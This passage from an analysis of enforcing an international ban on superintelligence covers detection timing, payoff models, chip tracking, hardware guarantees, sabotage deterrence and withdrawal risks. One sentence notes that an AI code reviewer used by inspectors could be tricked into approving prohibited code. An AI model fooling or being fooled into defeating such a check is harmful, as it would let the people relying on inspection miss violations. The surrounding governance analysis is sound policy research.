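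A violation discovered early may also look less urgent than it is. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan uses a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates, so the halfway point comes only after about 15 months. Inspectors who found such a project after a year would see it less than half finished, even though only six months remained.

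Gan also calculates that if a leading country and a rival six months behind both paused, and the rival secretly resumed, the rival would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its original lag because most of its progress came from copying the leader, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes. To stay ahead, the leader must detect the work and restart within those 12 months.

The time available to detect a violation shrinks as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. After a year the rival could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. Detection that takes ten months would come in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. A treaty that also limited chip production would slow this decline.

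These figures come from illustrative assumptions, several of them borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios. One assumption is that the rival uses its full national research programme, which fits a country that withdraws openly better than one working in secret with a few hidden chips. A country cheating in secret would probably take longer. If the rival had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, leaving less time to respond.

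### How likely detection has to be

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how good inspectors would have to be. Let *d* be the chance that other states discover a secret project in time and stop it. If they don't, the project is worth

V = (1 − r)G − rL

where G is the gain from success, L is the defector's own loss in a disaster, and r is the chance of disaster. If the other states do stop the project, the defector gains nothing from it and pays a penalty K. Counting compliance as 0, a government does better to comply if

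dK > (1 − d)V

With G at 100, L at 300 and r at 0.15, V is 85 − 45 = 40. If K is 30, the government complies only if it thinks the chance of detection is above 40/70, or about 57 percent. The table shows how this threshold changes with the danger and the penalty.

| Chance of disaster | Value of an undetected project | Detection needed if K = 10 | If K = 30 | If K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 89% | 73% | 44% |
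| 15% | 40 | 80% | 57% | 29% |
| 30% | −20 | None | None | None |

Once the chance of disaster passes 25 percent, a government can expect to lose more than it gains by cheating, even if nobody is watching. Governments that doubt the danger therefore need the closest inspection. These numbers are the potential cheater's own estimates, so secret intelligence methods deter it only if it suspects that they work.

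In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks the ban undetected, and 1.0 if its rival finds out and restarts development. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it is undetected and loses 1.5 if it is discovered, which puts the threshold at 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32 percent. The loss comes entirely from the end of a ban that the cheating country itself valued, and doesn't include any sanctions.

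The threat to restart deters a cheat only if the cheat believes its rival would carry it out. In the example the rival would, because it gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. But Gan also tries a version in which a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather wait than add to the danger, and monitoring cannot deter a follower that knows this. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race survivable enough. A great danger therefore reduces the temptation to cheat but also weakens the threat to restart. Supporters of a halt on superintelligence, who think the danger is very great, have the most reason to want a response that stops the defector rather than restarting the race.

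Deterring a rational government also takes less monitoring than reliably catching a determined one. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter, but a country that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three. International nuclear safeguards aim to detect about 90 percent of significant diversions of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). Reaching that level in the example would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires. This is more than both countries would accept, since the most they would agree to gives a 49 percent chance of detection in the first year.

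Countries need more monitoring as the time to respond gets shorter. In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive once that time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 19 months into the pause. The agreement could last until month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never sign if it cost twice as much.

### What inspectors would watch

The MIRI draft relies mainly on controlling chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and check what they are all used for. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 running at half speed would take four years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

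Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. They would also check that the medium-sized training runs permitted by the treaty use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of prohibited research.

New chips are the easiest to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from these suppliers to a registered data centre. Factories for frontier chips are still too large and complex to build in secret.

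Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They warn that knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. But if the coalition tracks every new chip, the hidden stock cannot grow, so this search is mainly a task for the start of the treaty.

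Satellites can help find large facilities, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre drawing more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. The table shows how visible each size of facility would be and how long it would need for a prohibited training run if its chips ran at half speed.

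| H100s or equivalent | Visibility if nobody hides the facility | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Looks like an ordinary building | 8 months | Over 600 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell apart | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable | 2 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | Detectable | 6 hours | 8 months |

The draft's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, while two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set theirs at 10²⁷. A facility too small for satellites to recognise could exceed the lower limit within weeks. That alone would gain the defector little, since many existing models used more computing power. Exceeding the higher limit in under a year would require a facility that is difficult to hide. But the higher limit allows much more capable AI, so compliers might have less time between the first violation and a dangerous system.

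Deliberate hiding makes all of this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not completely rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding the largest would be hard. Their estimates rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may do better. The estimates also cover only what size of facility inspectors could find, not how long the search would take. Gan uses assumed payoffs to calculate how likely detection must be, but does not measure how quickly real inspectors could find a project. So nobody has a measured detection time to use in the timing test.

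Inspectors could also watch purchases of chips, data-centre components and raw materials, and keep track of the hundreds to thousands of experts able to contribute to frontier AI or chipmaking, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including interviews, short-notice inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. An American scheme that rewards whistleblowers who report financial crime has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowing would probably work less well in a country that punishes dissidents' relatives, which is one reason Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families too.

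A broad ban would be the hardest to check, because people can run some existing models on ordinary consumer hardware, which a search for large data centres would not find. But the gain from such a violation would usually be small, because the state would have to keep the AI out of wide use to avoid detection.

### Chips that prove what they have done

Inspectors would have an easier job if AI chips could produce evidence of what they had computed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a small security processor to each chip to do this. The processor could also block work that broke an agreed rule, and a protective enclosure would disable the device if anyone tampered with it.

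The United States and China would each worry that the other had built a secret weakness into the security processor on AI chips. They could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other, or each could supply its own. If each supplied its own, every AI chip would have both processors and would lock if their outputs disagreed. Neither country would then have to trust the other's processor, but both would still have to trust the enclosure around the pair.

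Aarne and Petrie would also have inspectors watch production and test a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in a thousand, and a manufacturer had altered 1,000 of them, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

With 5,000 altered devices, the chance of detection would be over 99 percent. Random testing therefore protects well against secret large-scale training but poorly against the theft of a finished model, for which a single altered device may be enough.

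Some versions would need a regularly renewed licence to keep running. The coalition could then respond to a violation very quickly, because it would only have to refuse renewal. But a government might fear that its rivals would use the same mechanism to switch off its lawful data centres. The millions of chips without such hardware would still need inspection or registration for as long as they remained useful.

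### Better algorithms and existing chips

The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, training that requires 10,000 H100 chips when a treaty begins would require 1,000 about two years later and 100 about two years after that. By then, a project that satellites could once have found would fit in an ordinary building. A single invention can also reduce the computing power needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

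This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as training. Scher guesses that legal penalties and social stigma would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If effort fell to a tenth and progress fell in proportion, the first tenfold drop in required chips would take about 21 years instead of two. Both assumptions are rough, and AI that can do research could replace many of the people who had stopped.

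Small experiments would be almost impossible to find. Researchers used fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the new algorithms in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large models, so a state that wanted to rely on them would eventually need bigger experiments. Some of the most important advances bring most of their benefit only at large scale. Inspectors who missed the invention of a new method might still notice an attempt to use it at that scale.

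Existing chips would also let a state move quickly once it decided to break the ban openly. A country that expelled inspectors from data centres holding a million H100s could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about 23 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if the treaty had dismantled both existing chips and the factories that make them. Their draft treaty keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and relies on inspection and enforcement to make up for the shorter breakout time.

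If a country withdraws openly, rivals would know almost at once and could use nearly all the available time to respond. That still may not be enough if the defector needs only weeks. A halt on superintelligence that lets countries use AGI could make the problem worse, because lawful AGI could do prohibited research. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people used AI for as well as how they trained it. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before AGI partly because monitoring use would be much more intrusive.

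### Whether inspection would expose secrets

Even if inspectors could find violations, governments might not let them in. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has distinctive facilities and relatively few civilian uses, but military and civilian AI are often functionally identical and spread through the whole economy. Inspectors could therefore confirm compliance only by looking deep into a state's military and commercial secrets.

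Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies that joined would gain access to valuable markets. This could help states limit particular weapons, but would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Their objection applies best to a treaty that allows civilian AI and limits military AI. A ban on training above a certain size applies to both, so inspectors need to know how much computing went into a model but not what it is for. Under the MIRI draft, they would also check the training method, which is a valuable secret for an AI company. An army would not want to reveal what its data centres do. Scher and colleagues accept that verification under their draft could leak sensitive information.

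The usual reply is to verify compliance without showing inspectors everything. Aarne and Petrie propose hardware that could confirm that chips had stayed within the limit without revealing the model. Scher suggests that an AI could read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it contained prohibited research. Cryptographers are also developing ways to prove that a training run matched its description.

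Few of these tools are ready. Someone could trick an AI reviewer into approving prohibited code, or give it different code from what the company runs. None of the tools can monitor a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Inspections would therefore have to be intrusive early on, when the parties trusted one another least.

Monitoring also exposes secrets, a loss that its budget leaves out. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and finds that doubling their cost would prevent an example agreement. The same agreement would therefore fail if governments considered the loss of secrets as bad as the cost of monitoring. Privacy-preserving tools could thus determine whether states sign.

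### Sanctions, chip denial and force

The 57 percent threshold holds only if discovery always ends the project. Sanctions may not end it, because a government can endure them and continue. If sanctions were the only response, a defector with V at 40 and K at 30 would break the ban even if discovery were certain. If rivals stopped half of the projects they discovered, deterring this defector would require an 80 percent chance of discovery.

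The MIRI draft starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions. These might persuade a small country that depends on trade, but they usually take time to hurt, and the United States or China could withstand them for longer than a fast AI project would take. They are more useful as a threat made in advance than as a way to stop a nearly finished project.

Countries that control the chip supply chain could also refuse to sell to the defector. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. This would slow the construction of new data centres but leave installed chips running, so it would work best against a state outside the treaty that had little hardware. It would hinder an American or Chinese project that already had enough chips much less, especially if AI was improving itself.

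Inspectors inside a monitored facility could respond faster by having the power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that gathering chips in known buildings would let an operator cut the power to all of them from one place. This could stop a company that was hiding a violation from its own government, but not a government that had ordered the violation, because it could send the inspectors home.

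The draft's last resort is targeted force, which could stop a project within hours and would add to the penalty by destroying expensive equipment. But attacking a nuclear power could start a war that the attacker feared more than the AI, and a defector might count on that fear. Scher and colleagues think strong verification and enough political will could stop rogue states, but they acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

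### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that, even without a treaty, a state would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it could give the rival dominance. The state might secretly interfere with training or, in an extreme case, bomb data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM depends on a threat to strike first rather than to retaliate after an attack.

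Supporters of a ban could treat MAIM as its enforcement mechanism. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence could begin with each state's own spies and saboteurs and develop into shared verification. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations.

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that threatening to attack a rival's AI facilities would deter anyone. Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, nor could either know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that built superintelligence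 first might also be able to prevent the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an attacker has several easier targets. Leading AI companies have weak security, their supply chains are fragile, and the largest data centres produce too much heat to be easily moved underground. A developer could protect itself better, but only by spending time and money that would otherwise go to AI.

A ban would partly answer the RAND objection. A secret project would probably use a few hidden sites instead of hundreds of open ones, so an attacker would have fewer targets, provided it could find them. A treaty would also set a threshold for response, such as a prohibited training run. The objection would still mostly hold for a great power that withdrew openly and used its whole industry.

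Rehman and colleagues also argue that the victim of an attack loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would have given up by stopping voluntarily. K in the earlier inequality is then 0, and a government that sees any net benefit in the project will try it unless discovery is certain. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the developer would have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody attacked. A failed project would also waste whatever the state had spent on it. These costs make K greater than 0, but the threat of sabotage deters best when combined with other penalties.

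The two sides also disagree about how much time rivals would have to respond. MAIM's clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all AI research without humans. David Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI draft, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if this one came too late. The time available greatly affects how much inspection is needed. In Gan's model, a one-month response window requires 12 times as much monitoring as a one-year window.

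The greatest danger of MAIM, according to the RAND critique, is that it would make war more likely. Each government would watch the other's AI with growing suspicion, in what the critique calls a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race to superintelligence creates this danger anyway, and that MAIM would reduce it through agreed escalation steps, constant communication and inspection. Their reply is convincing if the alternative is an unrestricted race, but less so if it is a ban that both sides want to keep, because one government's readiness to sabotage a violator could alarm another that was complying.

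Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. Under his proposal, the United States would keep up with AI progress, improve its intelligence, and make its infrastructure and society more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller likewise aim to help the country survive the transition without trying to limit the pace of AI.

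Parts of this strategy would conflict with a ban. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and conceal some of its AI infrastructure to protect it from attack, but inspectors need to know where the chips are. A country that complied with the ban could still strengthen its power grid and computer networks without hiding anything. That would give it more time to respond if it discovered a violation late.

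States may also be tempted to sabotage each other when nobody has broken a ban. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma where each can sabotage the other's progress towards AGI. Mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. MAIM's supporters want states to attack only a dangerous bid for dominance, whereas the countries in Root's first model sabotage each other routinely.

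The incentives get worse when Root adds "wonder weapons", pre-emptive strikes or repeated play. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and loss of control. So a ban backed by sabotage would need both governments to fear those dangers, and each to be confident that the other would leave it alone as long as it complied.

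## Whether a ban holds over many years and many states

A government that breaks an AI ban usually has to keep dealing with the states it cheated. If they respond by racing too, the government gets a brief lead followed by years of costly competition, and may decide the lead is not worth it. States that would cheat each other if they dealt only once can therefore sometimes cooperate when they expect to deal with each other again.

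### How later punishment supports restraint

The simplest threat of this kind is a grim trigger, in which each state complies until the other breaks the ban once, and then races for good. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, mutual compliance is worth 3 to each side, defecting alone is worth 4 and mutual defection is worth 2. If two states play this game every year, a state that breaks the ban gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. It does better to comply if it values a payoff next year more than half as much as the same payoff today.

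The threat of punishment fails if both sides know when the game will end. Nobody can punish a violation in the final year, so both sides defect then. They then have nothing to lose by defecting the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A moratorium with a fixed end date has this weakness, unless governments fear losing control of AI so much that each year is an assurance game. If a moratorium instead lasts until scientists can show that AI is safe, nobody knows in advance which year will be the last.

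AI further weakens the argument that the threat of future punishment deters states from breaking a ban. A state that breaks it might gain a decisive strategic advantage before its rivals react, and they could then no longer punish it.

### A game that AGI can end

Abraham and colleagues built this problem into the second version of their RAND model. In each round, which could be a year, two countries choose whether to hold back or race. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in that round and they choose again. Until it arrives, each country earns an interim return from its AI: C if both hold back, D if both race, and F if it races alone. When AGI arrives, the game ends and the countries receive the payoffs from the single-decision version (A for coming first, B for coming second, and a loss of c for both if either was racing). As before, x is the chance that a country holding back beats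 one that races.

Under a grim trigger, both countries hold back if

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is what the violator expects to lose. The violation starts a race that lasts until AGI arrives, so the violator is certain to bear c. It also loses C − D in each round before then, and the average number of those rounds is p/(1 − p). The right side is what the violator expects to gain. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives while the violator is racing alone and has a better chance of reaching it first. Otherwise the violator earns F instead of D for one round.

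Let A be 100, B 20, x 0.3 and c 10. With these values, a single decision is a prisoner's dilemma because c is below the threshold of 16. Now let C be 5, D 4 and F 6.

| Chance of AGI in each round (1 − p) | Cost of a violation | Gain from a violation | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 3.4 | Yes |
| 50% | 11 | 9 | Yes |
| 62% | 10.6 | 10.6 | Break-even |
| 80% | 10.25 | 13.2 | No |

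The ban holds here only because each country expects the other to punish a violation. If each country had to pick one policy and keep it until AGI arrived, it would do better by racing at every value of p, because the other country could not respond.

A ban gets harder to keep as AGI seems nearer. Abraham and colleagues keep p constant but acknowledge that the chance of AGI may rise as knowledge accumulates. If it does, a ban could hold for years and then fail as AGI gets closer. Governments that foresaw this would have less to lose by breaking the ban early, so it might fail sooner than the table suggests. Governments would also act on their own estimates of p, so a false rumour of a breakthrough could damage the ban as much as a real breakthrough.

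Restraint is easier if compliers keep valuable AI. Suppose a broad ban removes so much AI that C falls to 3, below the 4 that each country earns in a race. When the chance of AGI is 10 percent a round, a violator then loses only 1 and still gains 3.4, so the ban fails. This ban is weaker when AGI is distant, because compliers lose out by their restraint in every round while they wait. It holds only if the chance of AGI is between about 14 and 50 percent a round. A freeze that let compliers keep present-day AI might raise C back to 5.

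Only benefits that a violator would lose, such as imported chips or foreign customers, can support a ban, because benefits it would keep add the same amount to C, D and F.

The RAND model fits a ban imperfectly because holding back in the model means developing AGI more carefully, with AGI as likely to arrive in any round as in a race. A ban that worked would keep AGI from arriving, so the interim returns would continue for as long as the ban lasted. That strengthens the case for complying if C is above D and weakens it if C is below D.

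### More than two states

In 2019 the United States withdrew from a treaty with Russia that prohibited ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. American officials pointed to Russian violations, but *Multilateral Arms Races* (Zagare 2021) argues that the withdrawal was aimed mainly at China. The treaty did not bind China, and it prevented the United States from deploying such missiles in Asia to offset a Chinese build-up. An AI ban between two states could fail in the same way if one of them withdrew to counter a third state that the ban did not bind.

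Zagare analyses this problem with a game between three states. Each state that complies loses 1 unit and creates 2 units of benefit, such as lower tension and a smaller risk of war. All three states share the benefits equally, whether or not they comply.

| States that comply | Each complier gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

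A state that complies loses 1 and gets back only 2/3, so it gains 1/3 by defecting whatever the others do. This makes the game a three-player prisoner's dilemma. If two states comply while the third defects, the two still get 1/3 each, which is better than the 0 they would get if nobody complied. But either of them could get 2/3 by defecting while the other complies. Each pair of states therefore faces a two-player prisoner's dilemma within the larger one.

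More generally, if n states take part and each unit of cost produces r units of benefit, a group of m compliers is better off than if nobody complied when

m > n/r

When r is 2, a group of three states needs two compliers and a group of ten needs six. If r is greater than n, the number of states, each state's share of the benefits outweighs what it gives up by complying, so no state has a reason to defect.

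A large enough group of complying states can also persuade the rest to comply by offering them a share of the gains. The three states' payoffs add up to 2 when two comply and 3 when all three do. The two compliers can offer the third a total payoff of 5/3, more than the 4/3 it gets by defecting, and raise their own payoffs from 1/3 to 2/3 each. This works only if states can transfer benefits to one another and the two compliers stay together long enough to make the offer.

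Zagare compares this with the naval conferences of the 1920s. At Washington in 1921, the United States and Britain quickly agreed on a plan to limit battleships. Japan resisted, but accepted after the other two let it keep a newer battleship and promised not to fortify some of their Pacific bases. At Geneva in 1927, the United States and Britain could not agree on what equality between their fleets meant, and the conference failed. An AI ban would probably also need a firm agreement between the United States and China before anyone could bring in other countries.

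Zagare's game suits a freeze, where each country's restraint slows the race a little. A halt on superintelligence is different if one defector could bring disaster on everyone. Suppose compliance still lowers each of three states' payoffs by 1, but the benefit, worth 2 to each, appears only if all three comply. A lone defector gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by complying, so it has no reason to cheat. This is an assurance game, in which states may defect because they doubt that the others will comply. Each state should comply only if it sees a better than even chance that all the others will. If their decisions are independent, each of two other states has to be at least 71 percent likely to comply, and each of nine others at least 93 percent.

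A state would again be tempted to cheat if it expected to gain a lot from building superintelligence and doubted the danger. One such government could be enough to break the halt, and a larger group of states is more likely to include one.

A grim trigger also works badly in a large group. If any violation made every state start racing, one unreliable member could end the ban. A ban with many members needs penalties that fall on the defector while the others keep complying.

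### Countries that stay outside

Few countries could build superintelligence soon, but others could still weaken a ban by refusing to join. According to MIRI, they could take in researchers who want to escape the restrictions, or host secret projects for states that had signed. Their companies could also sell AI services more cheaply because they would have no compliance costs. Companies inside the ban would then lobby their own governments against it.

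Small countries have a particular reason to free-ride because they get the same protection whether or not they help pay for it, and monitoring costs are large relative to their economies. MIRI expects the United States and China to do much of the early monitoring, and wants richer members to support poorer ones. Large states might agree to this because, in Zagare's analysis, a state that gains enough from cooperation may find it worthwhile to bear most of the cost itself. This is one explanation for America's large share of NATO spending.

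MIRI proposes rewarding countries for joining by letting them use the coalition's computers for medicine, science and other permitted work. Countries that stayed out would get no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and members could refuse to import their AI services. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise assist prohibited research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved abroad to continue such work would risk arrest.

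A group of outsiders might pool their chips and researchers, but MIRI argues that any rogue project would still depend on a supply chain the coalition controls. If the United States, China and their close allies all belonged, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and outsiders' existing chips would eventually wear out. MIRI therefore considers it vital to bring in every country that already has very large numbers of advanced chips, by offering trade and access to AI if possible and by imposing sanctions if necessary.

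This is a good answer to a group of small or medium-sized states, but a much weaker one if the United States or China leads the group, because the coalition would lose some of its control over chips and face a rival bloc with a large AI industry. MIRI also accepts that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it expected to finish before others could stop it. Members that were unsure they could stop it might then abandon the ban and race to build superintelligence too.

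A reader of another MIRI post raised the case of a drug cartel that hires AI researchers and buys up chips the ban has made useless. The reply was that chips would still have a legal market, because people could keep running existing models, and that few people know how to build frontier AI. That answer holds only while frontier AI requires rare skills and a great many chips.

### Cheaper computation

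Estimates of how fast AI training becomes more efficient vary widely. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a factor of ten or more is possible. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measures how little compute later developers need to match an ability that somebody else has already reached, so it applies better to a defector that is catching up than to one going beyond the frontier.

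Chips are improving too. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. The table shows how these trends would affect a prohibited project that costs $1 billion when a ban begins.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Yearly gain in chip performance per dollar | Cost after 5 years | Cost after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
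| 3 times | 49% | $560,000 | $300 |
| 2 times | 49% | $4.3 million | $18,000 |
| 12% (a tenth of the threefold pace) | 49% | $79 million | $6 million |
| 12% | 4% (a tenth of the present pace) | $470 million | $220 million |

In the top row, a project that only a government or a large company could afford at first becomes affordable to a small business within five years, and no coalition could watch that many potential defectors. In the bottom row, the project still costs $220 million after a decade, far more than a small business could pay. The rows differ only because the bottom one assumes restrictions on algorithm and chip research, the most intrusive part of the MIRI draft. Illegal buyers would pay more than the market price for chips, so the true costs would be higher in every row.

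Some of the slowdown in efficiency gains might happen even without restrictions on research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 could be explained by two innovations, the switch from an older design to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so much of the measured progress may have come from companies using more computing power each year. If a ban stopped that growth, efficiency might improve more slowly, and a small hidden project would gain less from the methods large companies had discovered. A state that withdrew openly and used all its chips would still get the full benefit.

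Limits on research also determine whether hidden chips become more or less dangerous over time. MIRI's post on cheating gives a rough guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s or their equivalent would escape monitoring, but cites no good estimate of how fast chips wear out. Suppose a state hides 100,000 chips and a fifth of those still working fail each year. About 11,000 remain after ten years. If training efficiency improves by 12 percent a year, the remaining chips can do about a third of the work that the full stock could do at the start. If efficiency triples every year, they can do thousands of times as much work as the full stock could at the start.

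The coalition could respond by lowering its limits. At the threefold pace, it would have to cut the ceiling on training from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within about four years to keep the same abilities out of reach. Within two and a half years, it would have to cut the largest group of chips it leaves unmonitored from 16 H100s to one. At a tenth of that pace, it would have 25 years to make the cut in chips. Each cut would bring more ordinary businesses and universities under inspection and give them a reason to oppose the ban.

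The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limits at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Scher and colleagues say the consensus requirement protects against pressure to weaken the treaty. But either country could also weaken the ban without breaking it by blocking stricter limits, because a fixed limit permits more capable AI every year.

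A late start would make all of this harder. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and adds that a government that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. If someone had already trained a dangerous model, states could not verify that its owner had deleted every copy. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it would take only a few, so inspectors would have to watch even small groups of chips.

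### Sharing the benefits

A state that lags in AI may comply with a ban more willingly if it gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is based on a similar exchange. States without nuclear weapons objected to a treaty that let five countries keep theirs, and won a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology.

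In the model, two states each try to be the first to develop transformative AI. Each advance along the way brings benefits, but any research can cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader shares an older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both race from then on.

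When the benefits of ordinary AI are fairly large and the final prize is very large, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share.

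Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology would succeed. The leader pulls further ahead while it pays, and stops paying once the laggard is no longer a threat. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to race if the leader breaks its promise. Sharing can work even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, provided accidents are harmful enough or the final prize is far enough away.

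The leader in this model goes on to build the transformative AI, so the bargain binds only the laggard. In an AI ban, both would give up the dangerous technology, and the leaders would share permitted AI with everyone else. A good way to share it would be to let members run models on the coalition's computers, because the coalition could then cut off a violator. The ability to do so would widen the difference between C and D in the RAND model.

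But it would leave the poorer members with little leverage. If those members had no chips or researchers of their own, the leading states could stop sharing without fear that anyone would start racing. MIRI's policy of denying chips to outsiders makes defection harder, but it also makes the leaders' promises to share less believable. Sharing technology, however, can make defection easier. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that civilian nuclear assistance made countries more likely to pursue weapons, although joining the NPT made them less likely to start a weapons programme.

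### Changes of government and withdrawal

The government that signs a ban will not be in power for the whole of it. If each American presidential election had a 10 percent chance of producing a government that withdrew, the ban would have a 59 percent chance of lasting 20 years and a 35 percent chance of lasting 40. China changes leaders less often, but a new leader, or a sitting one who reassessed the danger, could reverse its policy quickly. A rival that expected withdrawal might start preparing for it.

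Domestic lobbies could raise those odds. Barnett lists the influence of AI companies and society's dependence on AI among the factors that could make restraint politically impossible, and considers dependence harder to reverse. A freeze would let that dependence grow, since people would go on using AI and might want better versions. But it could also win support from companies selling permitted models, which would face no competition from more advanced ones. A broad ban, by contrast, would give nearly the whole AI industry a reason to seek repeal.

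The MIRI draft contains terms meant to keep one country's departure from ending the ban for everyone. During its twelve months' notice, a departing state would have to move its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment to places the coalition approves, or make them permanently unusable. The other members could then keep complying, because the departing state would have little hardware left to compete with. A state leaving over the cost of inspections might accept those terms, but a great power leaving to build superintelligence would have strong reason to keep its chips.

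Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that would not need the departing state's cooperation. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently shut the centres down, or both countries could put important AI facilities in third countries that could seize them. These measures would make withdrawal far less useful to a government that wanted to race. They would also require each government to let its main rival disable its lawful AI, so some would probably refuse to join a ban on those terms.

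## What states gained by breaking earlier arms bans

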